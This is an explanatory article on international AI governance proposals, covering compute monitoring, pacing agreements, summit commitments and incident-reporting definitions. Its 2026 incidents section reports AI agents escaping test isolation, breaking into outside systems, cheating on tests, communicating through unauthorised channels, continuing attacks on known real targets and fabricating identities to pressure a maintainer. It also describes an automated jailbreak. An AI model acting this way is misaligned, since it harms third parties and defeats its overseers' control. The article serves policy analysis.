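# Proposals for international monitoring and coordination of frontier AI development

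## What the proposals ask for and why they are international

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems. Since 2023, researchers, governments and some of the companies have proposed that development proceed only under international rules. The proposals differ considerably in ambition, but the same few requests recur.

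Common standards are agreed ways of testing models and reporting problems with them, so that a result from one company or country means the same in another. Monitoring is the regular collection of information about who is developing large systems, with what resources and results. Six governments and ten AI companies accepted a voluntary version of both in Paris in November 2026, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A fixed safety share would commit developers and public funders to spend a set fraction of their AI research money on safety. A group of AI researchers asked for at least a third in a 2023 consensus paper.

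Two other requests go further, and both also date back to 2023 at least. Limits on pace would control how fast frontier AI advances across all developers at once. Staff of several rival AI companies took a step towards this in late July 2026 with a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier": as Fortune (2026) reported, they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, and did not ask any company to slow down yet. An international agency would set standards and check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for civil nuclear programmes. Twenty-two political leaders asked UN member states in September 2026 to explore such a body, though the leaders of the United States and China were not among them, as the trade publication Biometric Update notes in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

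### Frontier AI and training compute

To train a frontier model, a developer passes an enormous volume of text, images and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal values, called weights, until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of advanced chips in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about the output of the largest nuclear power plants, and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

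Costs on that scale keep almost everyone out. Belfield estimated that international rules would have to deal with only five to ten companies, since no university, start-up or open-source group could raise the money. Chip production is even more concentrated, with only one to three companies worldwide carrying out many of the steps, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a diplomacy platform on AI safety, says the United States hosts roughly 75% of global AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. He gives no source, so these figures are best taken as rough.

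This concentration is the main reason monitoring looks feasible. Governments can count chips, find large data centres, and set rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. By 2024 the usual threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators would rather attach rules directly to dangerous capabilities, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so compute is used as a proxy. The proxy works as long as better models need bigger training runs in large central facilities. Belfield concedes that much better algorithms, or ways of spreading a training run over many sites, would weaken his case.

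### Why national rules might not be enough

A government can regulate the companies on its own territory, and if Miailhe's figures are roughly right, American law alone would reach most of the world's AI computing capacity. Proponents therefore need to explain why they want international measures.

The proposals are international partly because the risks cross borders. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, states that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A company may build a system in one country, host it in a second and sell it worldwide, under different rules in each place. If the model's weights leave the company's control, nobody can recall them. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators,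 also raises the issue of fairness. According to Biometric Update, it objects that countries without large AI companies are putting these systems into public services and critical infrastructure with no say over how they are built or released.

This shows that outsiders have a stake in American and Chinese rules, but not that those rules would be bad. If both countries chose strict regulation for their own reasons, everyone else would benefit without a treaty.

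The argument from competition fills that gap. A developer that holds a model back for more testing gives its rivals time to catch up. Miailhe writes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but that they move them as the race intensifies because they fear losing their edge. Governments face the same pressure. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that countries do not trust one another now that advanced technology has become an arena of strategic competition. On this view, each country would regulate less than it would like because it expects others to regulate even less.

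### A two-party example

Suppose two parties, whether companies or states, each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers below are illustrative and show how good each outcome is for the party making the choice.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

If the other party holds back, a party gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other party races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each party does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone do not help, because each party gains by breaking them.

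Detection changes the sum. Let the two sign an agreement, and let *p* be the probability that cheating comes to light, after which both return to racing and get 1. A cheat can then expect

4(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*,

against 3 for keeping the agreement. Restraint pays once 3 is greater than 4 − 3*p*, which is to say once *p* exceeds 1/3. With a one-in-five chance of detection a cheat expects 3.4 and the agreement fails. With an even chance the figure falls to 2.5 and the agreement holds. Inspectors do not have to catch every violation, which is just as well, since no inspectorate will.

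The one-third threshold depends on generous assumptions, though. Both parties have to know *p* and care only about the average result, and each has to believe the other really would go back to racing. Detection also has to come early enough to wipe out the cheat's lead. If a cheat who is caught late still gets 2 rather than 1, *p* has to exceed 1/2, and if the cheat gets 3, no probability of detection is high enough. False alarms also raise the threshold. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party one time in ten and the agreement collapses each time, honest restraint yields only 2.8 on average, and *p* has to exceed 0.4.

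Even a high *p* is not enough to start an agreement. A party that complies while the other cheats has an expected payoff of only *p*, which is less than the 1 it would get by racing too. So each party still needs some reason to think the other intends to comply.

These payoffs assume that the winner benefits from winning. Many proponents doubt that, because they think a race could produce a system that nobody can control, including its maker. If any racing brings an expected loss of 2 to both parties, a lone racer gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. A party that trusts the other to hold back then has no incentive to cheat, even without inspectors. But if the other party races regardless, the loss comes either way, and joining in yields −1 while standing aside yields −2. The danger therefore removes greed as a motive for racing but leaves fear. Standing aside becomes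 the better reply to a racer only if a second racer adds more than 1 to the expected loss.

Each side's incentive to race depends on how dangerous it believes racing is. A party that puts the expected loss below 1 still expects to gain from racing alone, and its rival cannot be sure which kind of party it faces. This uncertainty is probably the best argument for monitoring, even among people who think a race would be suicidal.

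### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build their own. Companies now report a good deal of automated research, but the full loop is still a forecast.

In GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Alan Chan and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies were assessing themselves, and they did not use a common measure.

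Having AI do 26% of the research would make the whole at most about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), assuming that people do the other 74% at their old rate and that the research needs both parts. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 100% it disappears, leaving only other limits such as the supply of chips. This arithmetic is crude, but it suggests why proponents worry much more about the last stretch of automation than about the first quarter.

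Chan and colleagues think the loop could be very fast. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, and since developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Each better generation of AI systems would enlarge that workforce again. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that extra research labour brings diminishing returns and that some tasks will resist automation. They think the feedback could overcome both, but call the evidence for this preliminary. More than 1,300 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The signatories warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it.

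In the two-party example, an acceleration of this kind does damage in two ways. It could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, which raises the prize for racing alone. If that prize were 10 instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed 7/9, or about 78%. And if years of progress fit into months, an inspector who needs half a year to find a violation would find it too late. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop verification tools before they need an agreement.

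### The incidents of 2026

Much of the urgency in the 2026 proposals comes from a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) reached real computer systems during tests.

The best-known incident took place at OpenAI in July. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents were largely trying to cheat on their test by finding the solutions elsewhere, and that they shared discoveries through unauthorised channels. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI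 did not intend to release, so a rule that applies only at release would not have covered it. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, examined the case at OpenAI's request, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models had not escaped their test environment, which was misconfigured and gave them internet access even though the prompt said they had none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) therefore describes the fault as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the fit between a model's conduct and its developer's intentions. That seems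 fair but incomplete, because one of the three models continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, and another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The most recent of the three stopped once it had worked out that its target was real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected the agents it was testing to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the human maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world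 harm.

AISI was initially unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a simulation. Follow-up tests in October made that explanation less plausible. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even when testers told it that its target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise, although its reasoning often recast real targets as simulated ones. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

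Meta and Google disclosed break-ins of their own, Google only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that industry critics blame many of these events on poor security at the companies. Since the tests ran with safeguards off or reduced, they are weak evidence about the products the public uses and do not show that the world needs a speed limit on AI development. They make a stronger case for common rules on testing and reporting. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

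The incidents have also been used to argue for domestic rules. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the American lawmakers behind several state laws also speak of a "warning shot", but they propose a domestic remedy. The Australian case fits the international argument better. An OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics on 18 June, and the public learned of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 24 September. The government said that the agent had accessed no personal information. The Associated Press reported that Albanese complained that an American company had taken too long to tell his country.

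## The calls of 2023 and 2024

The 2026 proposals repeat many requests that researchers first made to governments in 2023. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest early list. This consensus paper also calls for at least one-third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety. All 24 authors listed universities or research institutes as their affiliations, and four worked at Chinese universities. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao had each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

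Bengio and colleagues argued that AI was improving faster than the ability to make it safe. Companies were racing to build systems that match people at most cognitive work, and had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. AI tools were already helping to write code and collect data for their successors. The researchers saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, and thought AI might outperform people in many critical fields by the end of the 2030s.

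Nobody knew how to give an advanced AI system complex values reliably, or how to test whether it was safe. A system with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers. It might also gain power without doing any of this, because companies and armies under competitive pressure will be tempted to hand decisions over to AI and cut back on human checking. Society took decades to confront climate change, and Bengio and colleagues feared that decades would be too long for AI.

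This argument rests on what could happen, and in 2023 there was little evidence of dangerous autonomy. The main example was GPT-4, which researchers had connected to a web browser, chemistry tools and other software. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that agents can break into computers, but not that they seek influence.

Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to start by gathering information about AI development. Under their proposal, regulators would protect whistleblowers, monitor model development and supercomputer use, and require developers to register their models and report incidents. Regulators would also get access to advanced models before release, to check whether a model could replicate itself, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. National and international safety standards would depend on what a model can do, and developers and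 owners would be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could evade human control, governments should be ready to license development, to pause it when worrying capabilities appear, and to require security that can withstand state hackers. Most of these measures would not apply to small and predictable models.

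The list is clear about who should do what but gives little detail on how. It has no compute threshold, no design for an international body and no account of how one country would check another. As a stopgap until regulation was in place, Bengio and colleagues called on companies to promptly publish detailed "if-then" commitments, which outsiders should scrutinise. These commitments set out the specific safety measures a company will take if it finds specific dangerous capabilities in its models. This was probably the least demanding item on the list, and companies adopted it more widely than any other.

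The journal *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The October version would have given only regulators access to models, and only before release. The revision proposed giving outside auditors access from the start of development, which would have covered the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in. It also proposed requiring developers to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Under the earlier version, regulators who suspected a danger would have had to find it themselves.

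Shifting the burden of proof to developers makes sense when tests are poor, because a regulator can easily miss something. But if nobody knows how to test advanced autonomous AI, as Bengio and colleagues believed, no developer could honestly write a convincing safety case for it. Requiring one would then amount to a ban until the science improves. Some supporters would welcome that, but it makes the requirement much stricter than it first appears.

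### The pause letter, OpenAI's reply and the extinction statement

Several contributors to the consensus paper, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, had already signed a blunter open letter that spring. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce.

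The letter started with more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023), and had 27,565 by early May. Its sample of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

The signatories wanted a "public and verifiable" pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it. A lab also could not easily tell before training whether the pause applied to its next model. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) referred instead to models "larger than GPT-4". A lab knows the size of its own model in advance, but OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's. No leading developer adopted the pause, which was meant to produce protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a very ambitious goal for six months.

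The letter supported its case by quoting OpenAI, which had written earlier in 2023 that it might at some point be important to have independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the compute used for them. The signatories wrote that this point had now been reached.

Two months later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems far more capable than any that then existed. They suggested two ways to coordinate the leading efforts. Major governments could set up a joint project and bring existing efforts into it, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, an approach that people in 2026 would call pacing.

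They also thought the world would eventually need an international authority modelled on the IAEA. It would oversee any AI effort above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into practice. The authority would deal with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

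"Governance of superintelligence", published by OpenAI's leaders in May 2023, came closer to a working mechanism than the other calls made in the first half of that year because it also named something to measure. OpenAI's leaders thought that tracking compute and energy use could make an international authority feasible. They gave no figures or dates for the threshold for oversight or the cap on capability growth. They also exempted OpenAI's existing products, whose risks they compared to those of other internet technologies.

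Altman and his co-authors argued against trying to stop superintelligence, partly because that would require something like a global surveillance regime. A yearly cap would also require surveillance, because someone would have to monitor every large developer. The best argument for treating the two differently is probably that a cap leaves developers a lawful way forward, which gives them less reason to hide.

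Later in May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three main AI companies signed it, according to *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that quotes the statement in full. The statement did not assign anyone a task or name a mechanism, which may be why so many rivals could sign it. *Taking control* cites it in support of moving all frontier AI progress into one secure international facility. OpenAI invoked the same risk in support of a far milder plan.

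### The dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Most of these calls came from the West, and an agreement without China would leave out the second-largest centre of AI development. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) tried to address this through a series of meetings between senior scientists. FAR.AI, a research organisation, arranged the first with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) states that the meeting took place at Ditchley Park in England from 18 to 20 October 2023.

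Participants there addressed developers as well as governments. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Bengio calls on developers to show that their approach is safe before training and deploying systems. Russell adds that a developer who cannot do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." This idea, the safety case, appeared in the consensus paper some months later.

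The group met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of these abilities. A third meeting, in Venice that September, dealt with enforcement. The participants wanted states to prepare for AI emergencies that might come at any time (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024).

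IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require each developer to show its own government that its systems will not cross the red lines. An international body would coordinate the governments, and could later set standards for how they apply this requirement and use verification methods to enforce those standards. States could also make access to their markets conditional on compliance.

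This penalty, loss of market access, was new among the calls described here. Unlike inspection, it makes cheating less profitable, so in the two-party example a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter it. A country can also close its market without anyone else's consent. But the threat has little effect on a military programme or a developer content with customers at home.

Scientists cannot commit their governments, but Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) still supports such meetings. It argues that scientists can make the subject less political and build a shared understanding of the science at a time when states disagree about what AI safety means.

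These calls were not all independent of one another. Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, co-wrote the consensus paper and took part in the dialogues. Yao, who also co-wrote the paper, signed all three IDAIS statements of 2023 and 2024, according to the signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Western governments did learn something new from the agreement of prominent Chinese scientists, but much of the rest came from a fairly small group restating its view.

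### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The first official responses were voluntary. Seven AI companies made commitments to the White House in 2023, and a year later MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done. Six replied. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the magazine found some technical measures, such as watermarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and investment in safety research. The 2025 study scored companies on their public records and reached largely the same findings. Both inquiries had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

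Britain then invited governments and companies to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published outlines of their safety policies (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*).

On the summit's opening day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that people should design, develop and use AI in a way that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. The signatories also undertook to build a shared understanding of the risks and to meet again. The declaration sets no limits on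 AI systems and provides for no inspections or penalties, so it contains no binding commitments that an outsider could check. Its value was that the United States and China acknowledged the same problem in the same document.

A more practical text with fewer parties followed on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries (not including China), the European Union and a group of AI developers recognised the importance of working together on testing. The developers included xAI, which Musk had announced a few months after signing the pause letter.

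Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The Seoul commitments

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which favoured compatible national rules and an expanded network of AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as models that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, but it did sign the declaration of the following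 summit, held in Paris in February 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The Paris summit shifted the emphasis to the benefits of AI, and Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, thought this put the aims of Seoul in doubt.

The companies made more specific promises than the governments. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include American, European, Korean, Emirati and Chinese firms. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered commitments, which are close to the if-then commitments of the consensus paper. Each company would assess its frontier models for severe risks and set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable. It would explain how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds and, "in the extreme", would not develop or deploy a system if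 it could not do so. It would publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit.

The companies set the thresholds themselves, consulting their home governments "as appropriate". No body checks compliance, and there is no penalty for a breach. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders could argue that none of its models qualify.

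The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. A month after the deadline, seven signatories had not published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents. Nvidia published one later. By December 2025, the list showed the following:

| Safety framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| **Published** | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
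| **Something narrower** | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| **None** | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken their commitments, including all three Chinese signatories and, evidently, IBM and Samsung. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. However, the big American developers, which account for most frontier AI, had all published frameworks.

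The commitments in the published frameworks are harder to establish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard cannot fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored only the documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its framework suggests.

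The vagueness of the frameworks matters more than their scores, because the Seoul text says that one should be able to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Some frameworks had weakened over time without clear justification, although the signatories had promised to explain changes. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks fall well short of the detailed and independently scrutinised commitments that Bengio and colleagues had asked for.

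Some of this may change as laws begin to refer to the frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. Such a penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

The promise to stop in the extreme case has fared worst. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One of the seven outside experts who did the grading called the pattern a "moving goalpost". The institute itself is hardly neutral, since it wrote the 2023 pause letter.

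The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors fail to hold back. Companies could use such an exception as an excuse, but it can also help keep an agreement together, as in the two-party example, where each side pledges to hold back as long as the other does. This only works if each company can see what its rivals are doing, and the Seoul commitments gave them no way to find out.

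## Common standards for testing and incident reporting

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments each chose their own tests and thresholds, which makes their results hard to compare. A common technical standard would have to specify which capabilities to measure and how, what counts as an incident and how to rate its severity, and whom a developer should notify and how quickly. Governments could then write the standard into law or leave it voluntary.

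### What a testing standard would settle

Choosing which capabilities to test is relatively easy because companies already largely agree on them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), every company policy METR studied in 2024 set thresholds for capabilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously or automating AI research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar list in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* and adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

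It is harder to agree on how to run the tests, and a model that passes a simple test can fail a more persistent one. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which testers at AISI asked a chatbot for the ingredients to make anthrax, and it refused. The testers then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a step-by-step recipe.

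Two institutes could test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions because they made different numbers of attempts. If a model fails on average once in every 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it fail, while one who makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance.

The effort needed to break a model's safeguards may be a better measure than whether they can be broken. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model failed at some point. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, but another institute could compare its own result with this figure only if its testers had similar skills and tools.

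A standard also has to specify whether the developer's filters are on during the test. Testers learn what the model can do when the filters are off, and what a member of the public could get out of it when they are on. Regulators need both results but should not confuse them.

Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both submitted models to AISI while objecting that its methods differ from those of its American counterpart. Their objection is reasonable, but differing methods also let a company dismiss whichever result it dislikes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as "still relatively immature". That is a good reason to standardise procedures before standardising test questions, which developers could train their models to answer.

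### One incident and two definitions

Incident reports need a shared definition too. On 16 October 2026 three American agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator has imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an agent that robs a bank on a criminal's orders does not cause a control incident.

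The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 illustrates how a shared scheme built on this definition might work. The American agencies recommend planting canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. If a canary had alerted OpenAI, its staff would, under the scheme, have shut the agents down, preserved the model's weights and the test environment for investigators, and classified the event. The break-in was a control incident because, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and they got around the controls meant to isolate them.

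OpenAI would then rate its severity. A simple scale, for illustration, might have four levels:

1. An agent breaks a rule inside its test environment.
2. It reaches the developer's other systems.
3. It reaches an outsider's systems.
4. It causes grave harm, or its operator cannot stop it.

The Hugging Face case would have reached level 2 in OpenAI's research infrastructure and level 3 at Hugging Face.

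At level 3, OpenAI would have to warn Hugging Face at once and inform the American government within, say, a day. The American institute would then tell its counterparts abroad how the agents had got in and what traces they had left. Those institutes would alert developers and hosting companies in their own countries, which could search their logs. Such warnings would probably reveal more incidents. Anthropic found its own three break-ins only when it searched its test runs after OpenAI's disclosure.

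The American practices are looser than this hypothetical scheme. Companies report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency when the law requires it, and voluntarily share further information on incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. They should also inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

Suppose a second country copies its definition from data breach laws and counts an incident only if someone outside the company suffers a material loss, such as damaged systems or stolen personal data. Going by public accounts, the two definitions would apply to four incidents of 2026 roughly as follows.

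| Incident | Control definition (US) | Loss definition (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face** | Yes | Probably |
| **Claude models enter real systems from a misconfigured test** | Unclear | Probably |
| **OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal** | Probably | Probably not |
| **Agent tries to plant malicious code during an AISI test** | Yes | No |

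The Claude case is unclear because the models were doing a hacking exercise that Anthropic had set them. They were arguably following instructions, at least until one of them identified its target as real and carried on.

The definition used in the developer's own country usually matters most, because the developer and its regulator are likely to learn of an incident first. If that country uses the loss definition, a foreign government may never learn that an agent has been inside its systems. In the Australian case, the prime minister announced the intrusion 98 days after it happened. A duty to report losses would probably not have shortened the wait, because the agent had accessed no personal information. If only the foreign country uses the loss definition, the mismatch is less serious but still wasteful. That country would receive warnings about events that its own rules do not cover,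 and might have no office responsible for acting on them.

Differing definitions would also make national statistics hard to compare. The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded in ten test runs could count as 19 incidents, ten, or one. A country that counts actions will look more dangerous than one that counts tests, even if their models behave identically, and its companies will lobby for a narrower definition. But if the definition is too broad, officials could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. The American definition uses the word "significant" to prevent this, which leaves a good deal to the company's judgement.

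Countries may not use the same terms. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order requires American agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The agencies' full term is therefore "SI control incident", although it covers agents that few people elsewhere would call superintelligent.

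### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

OpenAI asked for common incident rules weeks before the American practices appeared. It published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September 2026, two days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council. The company wants the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models, including standards for recursive self-improvement.

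OpenAI has proposed international standards to complement national ones, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The proposal addresses three problems: national rules on testing and reporting are diverging, countries that act separately find it hard to coordinate, and few countries have expertise in frontier AI. AI safety institutes would work on common benchmarks and risk assessments, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and national industry bodies would run the process. Developers of open and closed models would take part, along with independent experts and academics.

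The standards could cover three areas, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports:

- **Progress towards recursive self-improvement**, including how much autonomous research goes on inside an AI company.
- **Human oversight**, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by people.
- **Incidents**, including how to classify, track and report them, with common severity levels.

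In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI official says the incident rules would cover incidents both in tests before release and in the outside world. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI also wants reporting thresholds and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to exchange warnings.

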